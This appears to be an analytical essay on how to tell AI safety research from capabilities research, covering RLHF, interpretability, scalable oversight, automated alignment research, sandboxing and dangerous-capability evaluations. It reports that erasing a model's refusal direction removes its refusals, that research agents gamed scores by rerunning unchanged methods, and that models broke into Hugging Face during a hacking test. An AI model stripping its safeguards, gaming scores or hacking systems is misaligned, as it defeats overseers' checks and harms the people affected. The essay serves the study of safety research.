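In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. If it gave two clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicted that a person would prefer the first with probability *e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂), so a one-point lead meant a probability of about 73%. The agent then learned to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, though it isn't clear how to write a reward formula for one.

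Christiano and colleagues wrote in their introduction that they did the work because it would help with misalignment between people's values and the objectives of AI systems, and because it would greatly expand what deep reinforcement learning could be used for. This record from the time shows that the researchers expected a gain in usefulness from the start.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful text, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but when the prompt asked for maximum bias, it was more toxic. It didn't improve significantly on two tests of bias, and it usually followed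 harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones.

InstructGPT was also much more useful than GPT-3. The contractors who judged its answers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. RLHF training for the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues drew two conclusions that a capabilities team could also have published: RLHF did more for helpfulness than making a model 100 times larger, and for their customers' tasks, spending on alignment was more cost-effective than training bigger models.

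The researchers saw this usefulness as part of the argument for safety. If aligning a model makes it less useful, companies have a reason not to do it, so a method with a low "alignment tax" is more likely to be adopted. Companies already fine-tuned models on human data, so the researchers also had to say how their work differed. In a footnote, they applied the intent criterion to their own work, saying that other companies wanted a model that performed well for a specific use, while they wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose models.

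OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT, its commercial chatbot, with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT apart from slight differences in data collection. How much of ChatGPT's success RLHF caused is still in dispute.

Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought researchers couldn't work productively on harder alignment problems until someone had implemented the basic solutions, partly because it is hard to interest people in how RLHF might fail if nobody has built it. More ambitious proposals also use its components. He thought RLHF added little to AI companies' profits at the time, since training on good example dialogues worked nearly as well, and that someone would have developed it eventually. He also argued that holding it back would lead people to underestimate what models could do, which would slow progress for a while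 and then make it more abrupt.

Oliver Habryka, Christiano's main critic in the comments, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. OpenAI's announcement doesn't support the first claim, because ChatGPT was built on a newer base model from the GPT-3.5 series. Christiano thought the free, public chat interface mattered more than RLHF, and that people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved.

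Commenters looked for evidence in two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained on examples that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003, trained with full RLHF. Christiano described the difference as real but modest. But the models' training data may also have differed in other ways, and someone who had tried both text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT found ChatGPT much better at dialogue. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose behaviour he considered bad enough to make it economically unviable. Sydney would be good evidence if Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but Habryka was relying on an outsider's guess about its training.

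The two came closer to agreeing once they compared assumptions. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised AI investment by $10 billion after he learned that Habryka was counting a total of $200–500 billion a year. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks. Habryka expected much more of the new money to go directly into building general intelligence, and gave more weight to the chance that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

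These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies four to eight weeks or more. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates cover slightly different things, but the gap between them is still large. If we assume, very crudely, that bringing powerful AI forward by a week cancels out a week of progress on safety, then to have reduced risk overall, RLHF would need to have advanced safety by more than a month or two on Habryka's figures, but perhaps only by a few days on Christiano's. Neither estimated the safety gain in weeks.

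Another commenter posed a dilemma: if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and differently matters, and that a harmful effect has to be weighed against the good ones. He is right that the dilemma fails logically. But the argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway applies to the benefits of the researchers' work as well as the harm, and Christiano used it mainly to discount the harm.

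He did accept one argument against his impact. Most of the research meant to follow RLHF didn't work well with models like GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later ones. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked at smaller scale.

RLHF is safety research by topic on most lists. The 2017 and 2022 papers also qualify by aim, though a team that uses the same method to build a chatbot may not. There is no agreed answer under the differential-impact criterion. Christiano doesn't think improving RLHF is alignment research by topic alone, and wants each project justified by an argument that it addresses an important failure. Researchers have kept finding such failures. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* says that RLHF brings new capabilities but still has many old problems.

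### Interpretability

Other people can use what interpretability researchers find, whatever the researchers' motives. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a chat model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Strengthening that direction makes the model refuse more often, and erasing it makes the model comply with harmful requests.

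In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to fix faults in other models. To counter jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction. This is a documented safety use of an interpretability finding, but anyone with a model's weights can use the same finding to remove its refusals.

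Interpretability has also informed the design of new models. Researchers at Anthropic described *induction heads*, parts of a transformer (the standard design for language models) that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests, one based on induction heads, to investigate why a rival family of designs was worse at modelling language. They then designed a layer that could pass both tests. A hybrid model with this layer slightly outperformed a transformer of the same size at predicting text.

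This is good evidence of influence, because the designers used the idea to find a weakness and built something to correct it. It is much weaker evidence that the new design wouldn't have existed otherwise, because the second test, in which a model recalls paired items, requires a similar skill and came from older machine-learning research on memory. It also doesn't show that frontier models became more capable as a result. Goodfire's hopes for interpretability are only plans, so they don't show this either.

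The subject criterion would classify the induction-head research as safety research and the new layer as capabilities research. This is a sensible description of the two papers, but it leaves out the connection between them. The aim criterion would probably classify Anthropic's induction-head research as safety research, but the same research done out of curiosity would be basic science.

People disagree even more about the effect on risk. In Ngo's discussion with Kokotajlo, Ngo thought highly of Chris Olah's work, but another participant considered it close to irrelevant to alignment, or about as relevant as the work of top capabilities researchers. They disagreed about how much the work had helped with safety, and a perfect record of its influence on model design wouldn't resolve that.

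### Scalable oversight

RLHF depends on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. Scalable oversight methods are meant for supervising AI systems when people can't reliably make that judgment. Ouyang and colleagues describe RLHF as a building block in several scalable oversight proposals, including the one in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Another approach, debate, has AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

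OpenAI used book summaries to test a way to supervise work that people can't judge directly. A person who hasn't read a novel can't easily judge a summary of it, so the researchers had a model summarise short passages, then summarise the summaries. At each step, people only had to compare a short summary with the text it came from. Because the project succeeded, it also produced a model that could summarise books, which is a useful commercial product.

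The overlap between safety and capabilities research is hard to avoid. Among the work Christiano finds exciting is training AI systems to give more correct answers where human overseers can't easily judge the results. If the training works, it also achieves what a capabilities researcher wants.

The effect on risk depends on how people use the better supervision. Suppose a programmer checking an AI system's code catches 60% of serious errors alone and 80% with an AI critic's help (both numbers are invented). A company could use the critic to stop bad code from reaching customers. It could also use the critic's judgements as a reward in training the next model, which would probably make that model better at programming. The paper describing the critic might be the same in both cases.

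The second use could still reduce risk, since a reward that misses 40% of serious errors can teach a model to write errors people don't notice, and training with a better one could remove that danger. But the same training run would produce both the safety gain and the capability gain, so a company could truthfully report it as safety work or as capability work.

There is less evidence of influence here than for RLHF, partly because the methods were slow to work. Christiano expected debate and methods that break a task into parts to become interesting with Curie, one of the smaller models in the GPT-3 family, but he says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Early oversight research is therefore less likely to have sped up capabilities much, but its early safety benefits were also smaller than he had hoped.

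Most lists count scalable oversight as safety research by subject, though Ren and colleagues' benchmark test would exclude much of it. It usually qualifies by aim as well. Under the differential-impact criterion, a method that nobody uses has no effect on risk, and one that companies use only to train stronger models may well increase it.

### Automated alignment research

The agents that edited the refusal direction were part of a larger experiment on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and invasions of privacy. Chen and colleagues assigned a team of five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to each failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their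 results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

On each safety benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, so a method that scored zero on one benchmark got zero overall.

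For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't worked on. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues rightly say this isn't a direct comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour in computing charges, while each human researcher cost $150 an hour.

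The work is clearly safety research by topic and by aim. It is harder to judge whether it reduces risk overall, because the researchers built a system for doing research as well as a set of safety methods. The scoring formula isn't specific to safety, so someone could replace the deception benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks and leave most of the system unchanged. Chen and colleagues have released the code, but they didn't test how well it would work after such a change. They say that feedback on capability is easier to obtain than feedback on alignment, and they worry that alignment may improve more slowly as a result. If they are right, a system like theirs could be better at capabilities research than at the safety research they built it for.

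The capability check used tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but it rejected a method only if the model became significantly worse. A method that made the model better at mathematics would have passed without penalty. This check is appropriate for showing that making a model safer didn't make it less useful, but it can't show that a project has no capabilities externality.

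A smaller study in the same paper is closer to how a company might use the system. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, the agent got the model to score 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. If this holds for alignment more broadly, it would make aligning a model much cheaper and could let a company finish its next model sooner.

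Automated alignment research could raise risk even if it adds nothing to capability. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that such research might produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning an unchanged method to get a lucky score. None of these attempts was among the methods they reported.

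The paper appeared in August 2026, so people have had little time to adopt the system, and most claims about its effect on risk are forecasts. AI companies might have built something similar for capabilities research anyway, which would reduce the harm from publishing this one, but nobody outside the companies can check whether they would have.

### Security engineering

Chen and colleagues used the operating system's isolation features to hide one benchmark from their agents, which could otherwise have trained models to pass it. Engineers originally developed such features so that several people could share a computer without reading or damaging one another's files. Their work now protects an alignment experiment from the AI systems doing the research, though they weren't trying to make AI safe.

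General security engineering fails the intent criterion, because it reduces harm from AI only as a side effect. It also falls outside most topic lists unless it specifically concerns AI systems. But it probably qualifies under the differential-impact criterion, because isolation limits what a misbehaving agent can reach, and access controls make it harder to steal a dangerous model.

The documented influence here is adoption. We can only guess how much risk it removed, because Chen and colleagues didn't run the experiment without isolation to see how many agents would have looked at the hidden benchmark. Better security also makes companies more willing to give AI agents real work, which could speed up development. Even so, the case is a good counterexample to the idea that people seldom reduce a harm much without trying to.

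The same work can change classification when its purpose changes. An engineer might maintain access controls for years to protect a company's trade secrets, then continue because the company now worries about terrorists stealing a model. Classified by aim, the work becomes safety research at that point, if it counts as research at all. Classified by effect, it may have qualified earlier, when the company first had a model worth stealing.

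### What the choice of cases does to the evidence

These cases show that the criteria disagree about real work, and some show how a safety method can come to advance capability. They can't show how often that happens, because anyone who starts with famous safety methods will tend to find ones that made AI more useful. RLHF, for example, is famous because ChatGPT was a commercial success.

Suppose researchers develop 100 safety methods, of which 5 end up in successful products and 95 have no effect on capabilities. If historians study only the five, they will conclude that safety methods always advance capabilities, although only 5% did. This selection bias also affects estimates of safety benefits, because people notice a product but not an accident that never happened. Supporters of safety research can introduce the opposite bias by choosing only methods that helped.

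A fairer study would take a random sample of projects from, say, a funder's 2018 grants and follow all of them. Before looking up what happened, researchers would record what each applicant had expected. They would still need to guess what would have happened without the grants, but they wouldn't have chosen the projects for their results.

Records from the time would also help with disputes about foresight. Habryka says he had been arguing for two years that RLHF was removing obstacles to commercial use, and that Christiano had thought such a large effect unlikely. He adds that he may be misremembering, but that some of the exchanges were online and could be checked.

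The verdicts below apply each criterion to the work as described here. "Disputed" means informed people disagree, and "unknown" means there isn't yet enough evidence for a verdict.

| Case | Topic | Intent | Differential impact | Documented influence | Main conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | Safety | Safety for the 2017 and 2022 papers; mixed for products | Disputed | OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT | How much later chatbots would have succeeded without it |
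| Interpretability | Safety | Safety or basic science, depending on the project | Disputed | Used in jailbreak defences and in designing a new layer | Whether designers would have found the same ideas anyway |
| Scalable oversight | Safety on most lists; often not by the benchmark test | Safety | Depends on use | A method for supervising book summaries also trained a summariser | How much better supervision will improve frontier models |
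| Automated alignment research | Safety | Safety | Unknown | Very little so far | Whether others will use the system for capabilities research |
| General security engineering | Usually not safety | Not safety | Probably safety | Isolation protects an alignment experiment | How much harm would occur without it |

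## Are dangerous-capability evaluations safety work?

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network. The dispute over human-feedback training was largely about how people later used a safety method. Evaluators, by contrast, deliberately do work resembling capabilities research themselves, because they can't find out what a model can do without trying to get its best performance.

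### From choosing a harm to deciding on a release

Evaluators start by choosing a harm to test for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described its choices in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, written under its earlier name. It began with risks that were both significant and plausible, and for which it or a partner had the expertise. It couldn't test every new model, so it picked those that seemed most likely to have harmful capabilities.

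Next, evaluators build tasks. AISI has 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to get into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It also has The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The third stage is *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training to bring out the most a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Evaluators often put the model inside a *scaffold*, a program that lets it act, see the result and act again. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, recommends that evaluators use at least basic fine-tuning for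 following instructions and using tools, plus the best scaffold available, but describes these recommendations as informed guesses.

A program or another model then scores the attempts. The developer or a regulator uses the result to decide whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards.

Most of these stages produce something that a developer could also use to improve a model:

| Stage | What it produces | How it could improve a model |
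|---|---|---|
| Choosing a harm | A description of the danger | Little direct use |
| Building tasks | Task sets and simulated environments | Problems to practise on during training |
| Elicitation | Agent tools, prompting methods and fine-tuning data | Product features, or examples to train on |
| Scoring | Automatic graders | A reward for reinforcement learning |
| Deciding on release | A finding about what the model can do | A list of weaknesses to fix |

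The grader is probably the least obvious of these. A program that checks whether an agent has captured a flag can also be used to reward the agent for capturing it, and developers need reliable rewards to train agents.

### How much elicitation changes the score

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training and measured each by its *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with compute *C* and using the technique performs as well as a model trained with compute *C*′ without it, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

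For example, researchers fine-tuned a fairly small model, Toolformer, to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, though the fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Most of the techniques in the review had gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase. But Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results, and many of the gains apply to one kind of task; a calculator, for instance, doesn't help a model write an essay.

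METR (2024) tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. With a simple scaffold, the model succeeded on 5% of tasks before OpenAI's fine-tuning and 30% after it. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant.

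METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to get much more out of a model that its developer has already fine-tuned competently for this kind of work. However, it had tried only some of the obvious techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface. The tasks also weren't specifically dangerous. Developers may have put less effort into improving performance on dangerous tasks, which would leave an evaluator or attacker more room to improve it.

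METR's agents stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on a task. Recent models can keep making progress for much longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average, which many attackers could afford.

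AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best recent models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest and hardest attacks first. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

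The gains are much smaller in some other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much more inference compute than evaluators usually allow. Average scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. They rose by only 0.3 points on both SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, and a medical benchmark. The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems, so it is quite imprecise.

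An elicitation gain also depends on the starting point. *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on software-engineering tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of about 1 point or less on the same two benchmarks, but they started from the highest published limits, about 7 million and 16 million tokens.

The scoring rule can also affect the results. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers and counted an attempt as successful if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking tasks, because a hacker can often see whether an attack has worked. Somebody asking an obscure factual question usually has no answer key, so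 the larger figure would exaggerate what the model can do for them.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with two commercial coding agents, using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Neither commercial agent seemed to do better. This suggests that METR's measurements weren't too low for lack of a better scaffold. It also shows that an evaluator can end up with tools about as good as a commercial product, at least for these tasks.

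### Why a weak test is unreliable

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, but a failed attempt shows only that the model failed with those prompts, tools and budget. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 test transcripts and found problems such as refusals and faulty use of tools. A model that refuses a task can get the same score as one that lacks the skill, even though it may be able to do the task for a user who gets round the refusal.

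*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites other researchers who improved a model's performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. A score with a fixed maximum can rise twentyfold only if it starts at 5% of that maximum or less, so the original result would have looked reassuring. A company that relied on that result could have released the model without enough safeguards.

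Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous skill (these numbers are invented). A weak test detects the skill in 40% of the models that have it, a thorough test detects it in 90%, and neither gives false alarms. A model that passes the weak test still has about a 6% chance of having the skill, compared with about 1% for a model that passes the thorough one. A company using either test could truthfully report that its model had passed a dangerous-capability evaluation.

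Good safety practice therefore requires work that resembles capabilities research, but it's unclear how much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests using about as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would, but acknowledges that the model could always be improved further, so there is no clear place to stop. AISI adds that malicious users differ in their skills and access to computing. An evaluator concerned about lone amateurs could reasonably stop much earlier than one concerned about a foreign intelligence agency.

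A safety margin lets evaluators guard against later improvements in a model's capabilities without inventing them first. METR's example protocol adds a margin for improvements that might come after the test. Davidson and colleagues suggest starting protective measures below the level of capability considered dangerous. But someone still has to run elicitation experiments to find out how large the margin should be, and one that is too large will restrict harmless models.

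### The label under each criterion

Most lists of safety research topics include dangerous-capability evaluations. The Singapore Consensus, for example, includes testing systems under risk assessment. But parts of an evaluation may get a different label when classified on their own, because a paper about a better scaffold would look like capabilities research if it didn't mention danger.

Under the intent criterion, the elicitation can count as safety work too, as long as the evaluator improves the model's performance only to find out how dangerous the model is. But it's hard to infer the aim from the test alone, because a company could run the same hacking tasks to decide on safeguards or to advertise its model to security firms, and it might well do both.

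Under the differential-impact criterion, the result depends heavily on whether anyone acts on the finding. In the invented example, suppose releasing a dangerous model without restrictions adds 100 units of risk, and a company that learns of the danger prevents such a release half the time. On average, the thorough test removes 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5 units of risk, and the weak test removes 2. But suppose other developers also pick up the evaluators' methods, so that the thorough test adds 1 unit of capability and the weak one 0.2.

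| Risk added per unit of capability | Net effect of thorough test | Net effect of weak test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk falls by 3.5 | Risk falls by 1.8 |
| 4 | Risk falls by 0.5 | Risk falls by 1.2 |

If the company never acts on what it learns, both tests raise risk, and the thorough one raises it more. The weak test could also do more harm than the table suggests, because a company that trusts a false all-clear may take fewer precautions than it would with no test. Evaluations can also cause harm directly. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* recounts that in July 2026, AI models broke into the company Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability.

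The case for calling evaluations safety work is that developers and governments can't set sensible restrictions without knowing what a model can do. AISI argues that repeated evaluations let governments track changes in capabilities and safeguards, and adjust their response. METR's 2024 experiment also suggests that evaluators may add little capability beyond what developers have already achieved. OpenAI's fine-tuning had a much larger effect on GPT-4 than METR's improvements did.

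The case against counting these evaluations as safety work is that developers can train models on the tasks and use the elicitation methods in products. In the discussion of the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one participant argues that evaluators either miss the relevant capabilities and create unwarranted confidence, or do "public competitive elicitation & amplification work". Another participant doubts that developers of commercial scaffolds could get massively better scores on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, even if they tried. If so, evaluators aren't missing much, and publishing their work doesn't help developers much.

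This dilemma depends partly on whether evaluators make their methods public. They could elicit capabilities thoroughly and keep their methods private, but other researchers would then find it harder to check the results. AISI's protocol favours more openness, calling for shared elicitation practices across safety, security and "broader capabilities communities", and for exchanging results responsibly. This should improve the tests, but it also makes developers more likely to use the same methods in their products.

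A company could also split the work, labeling the test as safety research and the reusable products as capabilities research. This is easiest when the parts use separate computing jobs. Suppose evaluators fine-tune a copy of a model to see how well it can hack, then delete the copy. The whole job served the test. If the company instead keeps the copy and trains it further for customers, that later training is product development. The split is much harder for a scaffold, because the hours spent building it serve every later use. Removing elicitation from the safety share altogether would be a mistake, because it would give companies a reason to run weak tests.

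### Four possible dividing lines

One way to separate safety evaluations from capabilities work is by whether their tasks or results are used in training, since that is the most direct way for an evaluation to produce a stronger model. METR excluded tasks that had played a part in developing its agents. It needed to do this to get an accurate measurement, because a model's performance on a task it has practised doesn't show how well it would do on an unfamiliar one. Evaluators therefore have a reason to keep tasks out of training even if they don't care whether their work counts as safety research.

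It is harder to keep developers from using an evaluation's results to improve a model than to keep them from using its tasks. If engineers read that a model stops too early in long searches, they can fix the problem without seeing the tasks. A ban on using results would also stop developers from using them to make the model safer. It seems better to limit the ban to the tasks, graders and recorded attempts, and accept that developers will learn something from the results.

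Of the four lines, who runs the evaluation is the easiest for an outsider to check. An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to want a reassuring result, but may still depend on the developer for access and information. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the model and a guide to setting up its agent software, and had to approve METR's report. METR's assessment of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, relied partly on what OpenAI said about training and elicitation. Such information can be useful. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 weren't misleading.

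Giving evaluators more access would help, but it could also make it harder to distinguish evaluating capabilities from advancing them. Dario Amodei has proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the proposal as giving organisations such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to systems and training processes. This would probably make their findings more reliable, but independence doesn't determine whether the work advances capability. An outside evaluator can advance it by publishing a scaffold that every developer adopts, and a company can avoid doing so by testing its own model and keeping only the score.

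Evaluations of unfinished models can be safety work too. A model can be dangerous before its developer finishes it, so companies have good reasons to test early. Results can also change during development. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A rule that labelled early tests as capabilities research would discourage companies from finding such changes before release. Counting only tests of finished models would exclude tests that could help improve the model being tested, but a test of a finished model can still help developers improve the next one.

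The last criterion is whether an evaluation's finding can change a decision. This is close to the reason for running evaluations. But almost any test can change some decision, including which version of a model to sell, so the criterion has to be limited to decisions about restrictions or safeguards.

Even then, it is hard for outsiders to apply. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) says that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. It also says that testers later told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The hacking finding clearly changed a decision, and the testers' warning may have been capable of changing one, but an outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI considered that warning and rejected it or was never going to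 act on it.

A company can make the claim easier to check by writing down, before the test, what it will do at each score. It also has to set the test conditions in advance. In an illustration from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A company that had promised to delay release at 20% could keep that promise and still avoid a delay by choosing the smaller token budget.

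### The lines applied to three examples

In the first example, a company tests a finished model on hacking tasks, using a threshold and token budget it set in advance. The second example is a reusable agent framework. In the third, which is invented, a company builds 200 hacking tasks for a pre-release test, and another team uses them a year later to train the company's next model.

| Question | Pre-release test | Agent framework | Task suite reused for training |
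|---|---|---|---|
| Do tasks or results feed training? | No | Depends on the user | Yes, after a year |
| Who runs it? | The developer | Anyone | The developer |
| Is the model finished? | Yes | There is no particular model | Yes for the test, no for the training |
| Can the finding change restrictions? | Yes | There is no finding | Yes for the test, no for the training |

The pre-release test is safety research under any reasonable use of these criteria, unless such research must be independent of the developer. That requirement would exclude developers' own tests, which are often the earliest chance to discover a danger. The work of eliciting the model's capabilities for the test should count too, including any fine-tuning the company does only for that purpose.

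McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiment in Inspect AI, a framework from AISI. Two of the questions don't apply to the framework, because it has no model of its own and produces no finding until somebody uses it. When an agent's record of its work became too long, the framework replaced the earlier parts with a summary so that the agent could continue. This feature is just as useful for a commercial agent on a long job. METR has similarly published tasks and a workbench that other people can use to run its evaluations.

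Labeling each use of a framework makes more sense than giving the framework one permanent label. Using it to run a dangerous-capability test is safety research, while using it to generate training data for a stronger agent is capabilities research. Building the framework is a mix of both, but building it may add little to capabilities if developers already have equally good tools, which METR's comparison with the commercial coding agents makes plausible.

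The reused task suite shows that knowing who runs an evaluation isn't enough to classify it. The same company runs the original test and the later training, and could assign both to its safety team. But once the hacking tasks supply rewards for training, the purpose of the work is to make the model better at hacking. The company might intend the model to help defenders find and repair weaknesses, which would be a safety aim, but attackers could use many of the same skills.

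If each computing job has its own label, the original test can remain safety research while later training on its tasks counts as capabilities research, provided the company logs the reuse. Draft limits on compute need a rule for this case, because otherwise a company could build a training environment under the safety label and later use it for capabilities. The company would also need new tasks for its next pre-release test, since a high score on the old ones might only show that the model had been trained on them.

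## What AI companies' own safety figures count

Before a company can publish a single figure for its safety work, somebody has to label hundreds of people or many thousands of computing jobs. These include awkward ones, like hacking tasks that started out as a test and later became training material. Readers usually see the figure but not the labels. Four figures from 2023 to 2026 differ in almost every respect:

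| Figure | What it measures | Share of what | Rule for "safety" | Who applied the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge: 20% | Compute | The compute OpenAI had secured by then | Purpose: aligning superintelligence | OpenAI |
| Glass.ai's 2026 estimate: 373 | People | More than 11,000 employees at four companies | Subject of the job | Glass.ai, from public sources |
| Anthropic's figure for July 2026: about 6% | Compute | Anthropic's AI R&D compute for one week | Subject of the work | Anthropic |
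| OpenAI's figure for August 2026: about 20% | Extra compute | The model use being monitored | None, as it is the cost of one safeguard | OpenAI |

### The superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It also announced a Superalignment team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint shortens the pledge to a promise to use 20% of OpenAI's computing power on safety research. That would be a much larger promise, because AI companies keep buying chips, and a less specific one, because safety research covers more than superintelligence.

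Suppose a company had secured 100,000 chips when it made such a pledge and had a million three years later (both numbers are invented). A fifth of the original chips is 20,000, or 2% of the later total. On a narrower reading, the company could meet the pledge by spreading a fifth of one year's chip time over the four years, which averages 5,000 chips. On the column's reading, it would have to provide a fifth of the later total, or 200,000 chips.

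Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team's compute never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. By then, OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Sutskever and Leike had left. OpenAI could have provided very little compute in the first year and still kept its four-year promise, but closing the team made that much less likely.

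Alignment researchers elsewhere in OpenAI could in principle have used the rest of the pledged compute. Their use could count toward the pledge because OpenAI had promised the compute to a problem rather than to a team. This is a version of the intent criterion, and OpenAI would decide which jobs were meant to address the problem. An outsider could check a promise to a team much more easily, by adding up the team's chip-hours, but the company could then satisfy it by moving people and projects into the team.

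### Counting safety staff

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to give the Mint columnist figures on their staffing. The columnist then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate. Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and in March 2026 estimated that 373 people at the four companies worked full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy. That was at most about 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

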